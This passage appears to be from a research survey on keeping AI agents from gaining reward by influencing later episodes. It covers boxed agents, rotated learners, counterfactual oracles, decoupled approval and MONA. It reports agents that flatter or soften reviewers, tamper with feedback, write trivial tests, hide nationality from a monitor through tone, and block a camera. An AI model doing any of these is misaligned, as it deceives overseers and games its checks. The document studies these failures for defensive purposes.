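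Their solution is to make the agent favor the first hypothesis from the start. BoMAI plans with whichever model of the world is most probable given its experience, and the starting probability of each model includes the factor

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to simulate events during an episode. A model in which only the room matters can put off simulating the outside world until the episode is over, when memory is free. A model in which outside events determine the current reward has to track them during the episode. If β is 1/2 and this takes ten extra memory cells, the model starts out 1,024 times less probable.

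Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will probably end up using only models in which its influence on the outside world can't affect its current reward. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true model. As preliminary evidence, they found the smallest network that performed above the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24, but another task with 24 variables needed only 400.

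The proof also concerns only what happens eventually. For the early episodes, the paper argues informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

### The operator comes back

The door blocks information during an episode but not between episodes. The operator leaves remembering what the agent wrote, may act on it, and may come back the next day. In the paper's causal diagram, what happens in the room during one episode can affect the outside world, which can then affect the state of the room in the next episode. BoMAI also learns from its entire history. If the operator were the reviewer of the ten reports, a reviewer who became more lenient during the first episode would be just as lenient at the start of the second.

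Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI has no reason to exploit this, because it places no value on reward in later episodes. They even make use of the operators' memory. If the operators discover that a convincing solution from BoMAI was wrong, they can start another episode knowing more about the problem and ask for a new proposal. In the episode after that, they ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Each round should make them better judges. The agent may still deceive them within an episode, but Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can keep adjusting the setup until it works.

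This answer depends on the agent caring only about the current episode. BoMAI has that horizon by definition, but a language model would have to learn it in training. If developers put a language model in the same room and it cared even slightly about later episodes, it could use the operator to influence them.

A more serious worry is that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterward, because it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

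In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, killing the operator. The room would be expensive, but the paper puts the cost within the budget of a nation or a large company. The algorithm is "wildly intractable" because it has to consider every computable model of the world.

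The design also limits the agent's usefulness. The operator has to grade each answer before leaving, so the agent earns reward for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. The agent also has a reason to keep the operator in the room. An early reader of the proposal noticed that if an operator asked whether some symptoms needed emergency treatment, the agent would tend to say "no", because "yes" would end the episode. A coding agent that needs the internet or a company's live codebase couldn't work in such a room.

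Two later variants are meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other variant, the agent tries to make the operator better at prediction. At the end of the episode, the operator states a probability p that some event will happen, and the agent tries to make log p high if the event happens and log(1 − p) high if it doesn't. The outcome may not be known until long after the door has opened, so the door can't keep the agent from influencing it. The designers instead have the agent predict the record of outcomes as if its own actions couldn't affect that record.

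### Rotating the learners

Context swapping accepts that an agent will change its environment and makes sure that some other agent collects the benefit. Krueger and colleagues proposed it for training in which an outer loop compares several learners. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners. At each step, every learner observes the copy it is in, acts, receives its reward and moves on to the next copy in a fixed order. With three learners, the rotation looks like this:

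| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
| Step 2 | Learner C | Learner A | Learner B |
| Step 3 | Learner B | Learner C | Learner A |

If learner A improves copy 1 at the first step, learner C benefits at the second, and A doesn't return to that copy until the fourth. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner visits the same copy twice in that interval.

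In the game against one's past self, rotation gives the later benefit of a learner's cooperation to a competitor. Cooperating therefore makes the learner score worse relative to its competitors, and the outer loop stops favoring cooperation.

Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those of learners trained without an outer loop. It also worked for Q-learning, which had sometimes settled into cooperation even without an outer loop. With rotation, a learner's current move no longer indicates the previous move in that copy, and none of the Q-learners mostly cooperated by the end.

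The one exception was with ten learners and a comparison after every step, where learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the outer loop replaces two of the ten learners at every step, so the learner that inherits a cooperator's copy of the environment may soon be a duplicate of the cooperator.

The method failed in the simulated news service. With the outer loop, rotating the 20 recommenders made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without the outer loop, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. All 20 copies begin with the same users, but each set of users then develops differently, so what works in one copy may not work in the next. The copies diverge because of the recommenders' lasting influence on the environment, which is what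 rotation is supposed to discourage.

### One reviewer for all the copies

Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies of the environment don't influence one another. Sharing an overseer breaks this assumption. Suppose ten separate learners each write ten reports, and one of them, A, softens its reviewer in the first round. Everyone else works honestly. With the grades from the original example, in which a softened report gets a 6, an honest one a 7 and a lenient reviewer gives a 9, the totals are:

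| Arrangement | A's total | Each other learner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody softens a reviewer | 70 | 70 |
| Ten reviewers, no rotation | 87 | 70 |
| Ten reviewers, with rotation | 69 | 72 |
| One reviewer for everyone, with rotation | 87 | 88 |

If there are ten reviewers and the learners rotate, A gives up a point and never again meets the reviewer it softened, while each of the other learners meets that reviewer once. If there is only one reviewer, A gets its full 87 no matter how the learners rotate, because every copy has the same softened reviewer.

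Whether training then favors A depends on what is compared. An outer loop that only ranks these ten learners would still put A last, by one point, because the lenient reviewer raises the others' scores too. But developers who compared this training run with an honest one would see totals of 87 for A and 88 for the others, against 70, and would keep the settings or models from the run with the lenient reviewer.

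Less obvious connections would have the same effect as a shared reviewer. Ten human reviewers might discuss their work over lunch. Developers might train one reward model on the ratings from all ten copies, so that flattery by any copy changes the standard for all the others.

The learners also have to be separate, which matters more for language models than for the tiny learners in these experiments. In the table, A's softening raises the combined total of the ten learners from 700 to 717, with or without rotation, as long as each copy has its own reviewer. Rotation only changes which learners get the extra 17 points. If all ten "learners" are instances of one model, that model gets all 17 points either way. If every instance softens the reviewer it meets in the first round, each scores 87 despite the rotation, because other instances have already softened the reviewers it meets later.

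Comparing whole models by their totals would then reward the softening. A model might choose it anyway if it treated other instances' rewards as its own or predicted that they would choose as it does. Rotation therefore needs learners with different weights, but an outer loop that copies weights keeps making them more alike. Training ten separate large models to guard against this would be very expensive.

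### Answers nobody reads

If people read an AI's forecast, the forecast can change what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a system that earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. An oracle, in this sense, is an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
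2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will see what it wrote.
3. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic grader waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then shows people the answer.

The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule that honest estimates maximize, such as −(F − o)². Since only hidden answers count, the best answer is the average outcome to expect if nobody reads it. The oracle can't raise its score by manipulating its readers, because an answer with readers earns nothing.

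Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 when the forecast is hidden, the network predicts 6, but the company earns 7.8 when that forecast is public.

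An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could have removed that error by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be correct only because people believed it. The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy to avoid such predictions. This is an advantage for warnings, because people want to know what will go wrong if nobody acts.

The method also requires about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples if the system hides 1% of answers, and people never get to use those 1,000 answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the agent uses for planning. This avoids wasting real answers, but developers need an agent whose planning model they can specify directly.

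Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the counterfactual oracle design in ordinary machine learning terms. After the model has answered a set of questions, developers pick a random sample of them for training. People or programs then produce the correct answers to those questions without seeing the model's. This training continues for as long as the model is in use. If the model can't predict which questions the developers will pick, it can't behave well only on those.

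Hiding the graded answers removes the reward for manipulating readers, but the public answers still influence them, so the correct answers have to be independent of the public answers too. In the company example, hiding this quarter's forecast doesn't undo the effect of last quarter's, which investors read. An oracle that cared about later episodes could use its public forecasts to make future profits easier to predict, and then do better on the hidden forecasts. The same would happen with the ten reports if the person grading the hidden reports had also read the public ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore make their safety claim only for tasks that "remain episodic".

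The grader also needs something to check the answer against. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. A research report may have no correct version to compare it with, and if a person grades it instead, the report is no longer hidden from everyone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle whenever the system hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle could expect this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The same problem arises by accident if several companies use oracles to forecast the same stock market. If each company independently hides 1% of its answers, then when one hides a forecast, a given rival still publishes its own 99% of the time. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. A comment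 on Wei Dai's post suggests that the companies would have to coordinate to hide their answers at the same time.

Alex Turner objected to the idea of a grader beyond the model's influence, because the grade comes from a physical machine and the model might find a way to tamper with it. Wei Dai thought the risk was much smaller than with graders who read the answers, but he came to agree that careful grading wasn't enough. Developers would want a model that tries to match the correct answer while ignoring any power it has to change that answer. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure training would produce one.

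Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle whose answers people always read, but which can choose only from a short list of safe answers. These answers can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose developers believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't grade the first half until they have both, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message that gets both released. To prevent this, developers can grade and reward the first oracle, and shut it down, before starting the second. When developers can settle rewards this promptly, later episodes also have less opportunity to change the rewards of earlier ones.

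### Resets, fresh reviewers and wiped memory

Most developers will want simpler measures. A coding agent can start each training attempt in a new container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that the developers delete afterward. This is already common, partly because an attempt that inherits another's files isn't a fair comparison. Developers can also assign a new reviewer to each report and erase the agent's notes between tasks. Each measure cuts a different connection:

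| Measure | What it cuts | What can still get through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New container | Files, programs and settings left behind | Anything outside the container, such as a shared database | Time to set up, and no long-running projects |
| Fresh reviewer | One person's memories, habits and fatigue | Shared guidelines, and conversations between reviewers | Reviewers who don't know the project |
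| Wiped memory | Notes, summaries and stored ratings | What training has already put into the weights | Everything useful the agent had learned |

Reviewers don't have to be new every time. Suppose each report goes to someone picked at random from a pool of M people, and softening a reviewer affects only that person. Softening the first reviewer still lowers that report's grade by 1 point, but the expected gain on the nine later reports falls from 18 points to

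18/M

An agent that valued all ten grades equally would gain nothing by softening if the pool had at least 18 people. If one flattering sentence worked as well as softening but lowered the grade by only 0.1 points, the pool would need 180 people. The pool would also have to grow with the number of remaining reports, because the agent's gain depends on how often it can expect to meet the same reviewer again.

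Rotating reviewers can make patterns across episodes harder to notice. Someone who reads all ten reports may see that each one repeats the same excuse or flatters a little more than the last, but ten people who read one each may not. Developers could keep the episodes isolated and still look for such patterns by having another person read the whole series without grading it, as long as that person's opinions don't affect the graders or the choice of which model to keep.

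A judge model with fixed weights and no memory is cheap and comes close to being a fresh reviewer for every report. However, its weaknesses are the same every time, so an agent that discovers one can exploit it in every episode. This isn't cross-episode influence, because the judge never changes, but the exploit would earn less reward if reviewers rotated.

Wiping memory is hardest to accept for agents that are supposed to learn from experience. If Shao and colleagues had erased their customer-service agent's memory after every conversation, it would not have learned to grant unreasonable refunds, but it would also have forgotten each customer's history. A narrower fix might be to store what the agent did but not how it was rated, so that it keeps the history without learning that refunds earn high ratings. Another compromise is to favor recent memories, which was associated with fewer violations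 in tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues.

Isolation during training can also hide an agent's concern for later episodes. Training can't discourage this concern if no episode can affect another, so it may appear only in deployment, where users return and files persist. Connected episodes would let training penalize the concern, but they would also let an outer loop select for it. Developers who expect to deploy an agent with a lasting memory could train it mostly in isolation and then test it in a small set of connected episodes, without using the results to choose between models.

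### Comparing training with and without rotation

Developers can't always tell from the code whether a training method favors influence on later episodes. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer describes a method that uses only the current episode's result. It replaces all the model's parameters with random ones after a failure and leaves them unchanged after a success. After a very long time, the surviving model will probably be one that succeeds in episode after episode, and one way to do that is to use each episode to make the next one easier. The researcher Paul Christiano replied that he knew of no mechanical way to check for this. He suggested asking whether a method is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes.

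Rotation offers a way to put that question to an experiment. Developers can run the same training twice, once with each learner staying in its own environment and once with the learners rotating, and compare how behavior and later rewards change. Krueger and colleagues did much of what this requires when they compared recommenders with and without an outer loop. A version for agents that write reports could go as follows:

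1. Train several separate learners, each with its own reviewer, and have an outer loop compare them by their total grades. Repeat the training with the same seeds, but rotate the learners among the reviewers.
2. At regular intervals, count how often the reports flatter the reviewer or argue for lenient grading.
3. At the same intervals, have the reviewers regrade a fixed set of old reports, mixed in with new ones. If the grades go up, the reviewers have become more lenient, since the old reports haven't improved.
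4. Have outside reviewers grade a sample of new reports, and compare the two conditions at points where the quality of the work is equal.
5. Run both conditions again without the outer loop.

Comparing learners at equal quality matters because rotation can slow learning, as it did for the recommenders, and a rotated learner might flatter less only because it has learned less overall. The runs without an outer loop also help with this problem, because they show what rotation does when nothing is comparing the learners.

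| Result without rotation, compared with rotation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More flattery, and grades on old reports rise more | Learners are benefiting from their own influence on reviewers |
| Equal flattery, but grades on old reports rise more | Reviewers are getting used to one learner's work, without training having favored it |
| No difference in either | Training isn't favoring influence, or rotation isn't separating the learners |

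The last result is the hardest to interpret, because the news service would have produced it even though the outer loop there did increase the recommenders' influence on their users. Developers can check whether their test would miss such an effect by planting a known incentive. For example, they could program simulated reviewers to become lenient after a particular phrase that lowers the current grade. If the learners pick up the phrase without rotation but not with it, the test can detect at least that incentive. If they pick it up in both conditions, the learners are probably too alike or the environments are still connected.

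The test also needs many runs, because a handful can give a misleading result, as the first five Q-learning runs did. For a large language model, even five pairs of training runs may be too expensive, so developers would probably have to run the comparison on smaller models, which may be too weak to exploit the incentive.

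## Changing which effects the agent is paid for

Isolation keeps one episode from affecting another, but it often removes the memory and shared history that make an agent useful. Developers can instead let episodes affect each other and calculate rewards so that the agent gains nothing from that influence. In the ten-report example, the same reviewer would still read every report and might still become lenient, but this leniency would no longer raise any score used in training.

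### Tracing the routes to a reward

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of the routes by which an agent's choices can affect its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use such drawings to work out what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards that training maximizes, and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. For the first of the ten reports, the diagram contains this path:

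first report □ → reviewer's later judgment ○ → grades on reports 2 to 10 ◇

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the term "instrumental control incentive" for an agent's incentive to influence something as a means to reward. An agent can have such an incentive only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

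If training rewards each report separately, later grades don't count toward the first report's reward, so the first report isn't rewarded for making the reviewer more lenient later. Later grades do count if the ten reports share a reward or an outer loop compares ten-report totals. Softening the reviewer can also be rewarded within a single report if it happens quickly enough to raise the current grade.

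### Scoring as if the reviewer hadn't changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose ignoring any reward that the agent gains through a chosen part of the world. They call this part the "delicate state". It is something that designers can't easily write a reward for and that an agent could easily manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent's score for an action a is

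U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the value the delicate state Z would have had if the agent had taken a default action ā instead. Ordinary training uses U(a, Z_a), which includes whatever the action did to Z.

For the reviewer, let Z be the strictness of the grading and let the default be an honest first report. A softened first report still gets a 6, but the score counts each of the other nine reports as a 7, which is what a strict reviewer would have given. The total is 69, compared with 70 for honest work. With ordinary totals, softening would get 87 and honest work 70.

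Developers have to estimate what Z would have been. They can simulate a trustworthy default policy, assume some typical rate of change, or freeze Z at its present value. To freeze it, they might train a judge model on the reviewer's grades from before the agent started work, then train the agent only on that model's scores. The estimate always rests on assumptions, because the formula combines two histories that can't both happen. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure the result directly, although a simulation can calculate it.

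An agent trained this way can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. In one small test, an agent is fetching ice cream and a person blocks the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short one earns 10 once the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent scored as if the person's position were fixed takes the long path, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one.

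Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. The outer loop then compared recommenders by a score that excluded changes in interests. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating Z reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Rotating the recommenders slowed the drift at first but later increased it, because rotation eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

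### Learning a standard the agent can't move

Some agents learn their goal while pursuing it, for instance by inferring from a reviewer's grades what makes a good report. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare this to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In their example, banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

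A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible reward function, h is the history of what the agent did and saw, and μ is a possible world. The agent's actions affect h, and so how much it learns about which world it is in, but they don't affect P(R | μ), the link between the world and the right goal. For example, if both parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what they think.

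An agent can gain by manipulating its goals even if it can't shift the odds between them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so Armstrong and colleagues call the process "unriggable", but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

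In a test of the parent example on a small grid, money lay to the north, a stethoscope lay to the south, and each move deducted 0.1 points. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary learner walked to the mother to get the answer "banker", then went back for the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 and been better by either standard. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking, which left the question undecided, and took the money. This was worth 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the parents' standard.

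Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. If its goal is instead to maximize the function someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. A learner built this way got the best possible score in both grid tests.

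In the reviewer example, this method would have the agent aim for the standard that the reviewer would have used after reading ten plain reports from a fixed, harmless program. Making the real reviewer more lenient doesn't change that standard, but neither do legitimate corrections. If the agent's first report exposes a mistake in the grading guide and the reviewer corrects it, the agent may keep following the uncorrected guide, since the harmless program would never have found the mistake. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may still have an incentive to learn about the standard, and might do so by undesirable means such as forceful interrogation. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so developers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

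### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Decoupled approval separates what the agent does from what the overseer rates. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a version for policy-gradient training:

1. In situation s, the policy picks an action a and, independently, a second action k, using the same probabilities for both.
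2. The agent carries out a.
3. The overseer rates k, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes k more or less likely, depending on the rating d:

Δθ = α d ∇θ log πθ(k | s)

Suppose softening works immediately, so submitting the softened version of a report adds 2 points to the next grade the reviewer gives. The honest version deserves a 7 and the softened one a 6.

| | Agent submits the honest version | Agent submits the softened version |
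|---|---|---|
| Reviewer grades the honest version | 7 | 9 |
| Reviewer grades the softened version | 6 | 8 |

Ordinary training grades the version that the agent submits, so it compares the honest version's 7 with the softened version's 8 and favors softening. With decoupled approval, the version to grade is chosen independently of the version to submit, and the honest one scores a point higher in either column. In the update rule, the 2 extra points multiply ∇θ log πθ(k | s), whose average is zero when k is independent of a. The reviewer's leniency therefore adds noise to training but doesn't bias it. The same holds if the leniency lasts into later episodes.

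Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The researchers counted an agent as tampering in an episode if the feedback it received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
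|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding each action only for its own approval, not for later feedback. An agent trained this way tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level seen in an agent that couldn't affect its rewards by tampering. But the approval came from a program trained on the true rewards, and human ratings would be less accurate. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

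The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. It fails for what the researchers call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings in particular, such as a report arguing that reports like it deserve high grades. A reviewer also has to read a version to grade it, and reading it can change the reviewer's mind. *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that perfect decoupling is impossible. It gives the example of an agent planning to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it, but one who doesn't read it will be worse at judging what the novel would do.

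### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* was written by a team at Google DeepMind, whose method divides a long episode into steps and trains on each step alone. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) In each situation s, training favors the action a with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only through steps that look worthwhile to the overseer.

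Suppose the ten reports are ten steps of one long project with a shared reward. Ordinary training would favor softening, which earns 87 points in total, over honesty, which earns 70. Under MONA, the first report earns 7 points if it is honest and 6 if it is softened, plus the overseer's forecast of how much it will help the rest of the project. Softening would earn more only if the overseer expected the softened report to help by over a point more than the honest one.

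MONA limits credit within an episode to single steps, so each step becomes its own episode under the shared-reward definition. If the ten reports already had separate rewards, the first report got no credit for later grades, and MONA would have no such credit to remove. MONA also doesn't stop an outer loop from comparing models by their ten-report totals. Its method can still be used across separate episodes to reward useful preparation, such as leaving clear notes for the next report, without linking the rewards.

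The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its own tests trivial. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorts. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote themselves but higher on hidden ones. (The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", so that training had something to improve.)

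In a loan task, the model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor looking for references to nationality didn't catch this. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

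The last setting was a grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The ordinary agent first blocked the camera watching the hole, then pushed in two boxes for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers started from an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA agent in the programming experiment didn't write trivial tests too, since such tests can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the grading model probably slightly preferred thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA may therefore need an overseer who rates the preparation for a trick at least slightly below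 honest work. If so, it would discourage a softened report that loses a point, but not a flattering sentence that loses nothing.

The result also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the forecast. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent went back to conveying nationality through its tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. Likewise, if developers raised the reward for the first report whenever later grades turned out well, the 18 points from softening would count again. Those points can also count under a forecast if the forecaster is too accurate. Traders in a prediction market on the project's total grade might foresee that the reviewer would become lenient, and the overseer would then reward the softening without knowing why.

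An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing influence between episodes. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each could afford to bid more than the other in half of them. The researchers used MONA to train the agents on one auction at a time. They expected ordinary training on the whole series to teach the agents to take turns winning at tiny prices. The agents tried this, and some signaled their limits through opening bids as low as 0.0001, but they always went back to competing. The researchers attribute this to their training setup. Because no lasting collusion developed, the experiment couldn't show whether crediting each auction separately prevents it.

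MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't see, even brilliant ones. The paper's example is Move 37, which baffled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. For this reason, the January 2025 paper didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

### Unpaid effects still happen

An agent may change its reviewer even if it is not rewarded for doing so. In the news simulation, even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted users' interests, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders shifted them faster, since they showed each user the same topics more often. The path-specific score removed the reward for causing this drift, but the drift continued more slowly. A reviewer's standards could drift in the same way.

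Farquhar and colleagues reply that an agent with no reason to manipulate people won't search for effective ways to do it. They compare the delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer. Suppose one phrase in 10,000 would make the reviewer much more lenient. An agent that picks its phrases for other reasons will rarely use it, while an agent that gains from leniency may find it and put it in every report.

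This reply works only if ordinary behavior rarely causes harm, a condition they call stability. One bad example can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that a system is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. A single reviewer who reads one agent's work every day doesn't have that protection.

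The reply is weakest when the harmful effect accompanies something that training does reward. If flattery raises the current grade, training will teach the agent to flatter, and the reviewer will later be more lenient as a side effect. MONA can't prevent this, because the flattery is rewarded within a single step.

All four methods also work by changing what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the model learns. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe an agent that reasons about its own goals and chooses a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Reinforcement learning wouldn't reward that action, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also be inclined to take it.

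### An agent that never cooperates with its copies

Another approach is to change how the agent reasons. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would keep a myopic agent from acting on behalf of other episodes. An agent that followed it would:

1. always defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem;
2. always try to cheat on deals with agents it can't communicate with, and be unable to bind itself to a promise in advance;
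3. never reason from uncertainty about which episode it is in or whether it is in a simulation;
4. never pay in a counterfactual mugging;
5. never turn itself into an agent without these traits, or build one.

Causal decision theory (CDT) satisfies the first, second and fourth conditions and perhaps the third. The Kimi experiment suggests that training can push a model toward it. But Xu and Hubinger expect a CDT agent to violate the last condition, because other decision theories earn more in many situations. Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor will examine the agent tonight. If the agent stays as it is, it will take both boxes and get $1,000. Making itself into an agent that takes only the opaque box would cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 there, so CDT recommends the change.

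An agent that cares only about its current episode has less reason to change itself, since the benefits would mostly come later. The danger is greater if it also has a long-term goal. In his comment on the post, Mallen considers the ban on self-modification hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to prevail when a model reasons at length.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could build such an agent. One felt "a sense of doom" at relying on AIs that are more capable than people in many ways but kept dumb in a few others. Someone replied that the agent wouldn't be dumb by its own standards, and would think that agents who cooperate with their copies were giving up reward for nothing. The first commenter also objected that an agent can be certain of its situation and still be wrong, for instance about being in a simulation. Developers would have to give it a quite specific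 belief about where it came from, and the commenter didn't think they could control a model's beliefs that precisely.

It is also unclear how to train for these traits. One participant in the discussion thought that rewarding myopic behavior would probably not be enough, and preferred to have an overseer examine the model's internal reasoning during training. Researchers would first have to find out what myopic reasoning looks like inside a model.
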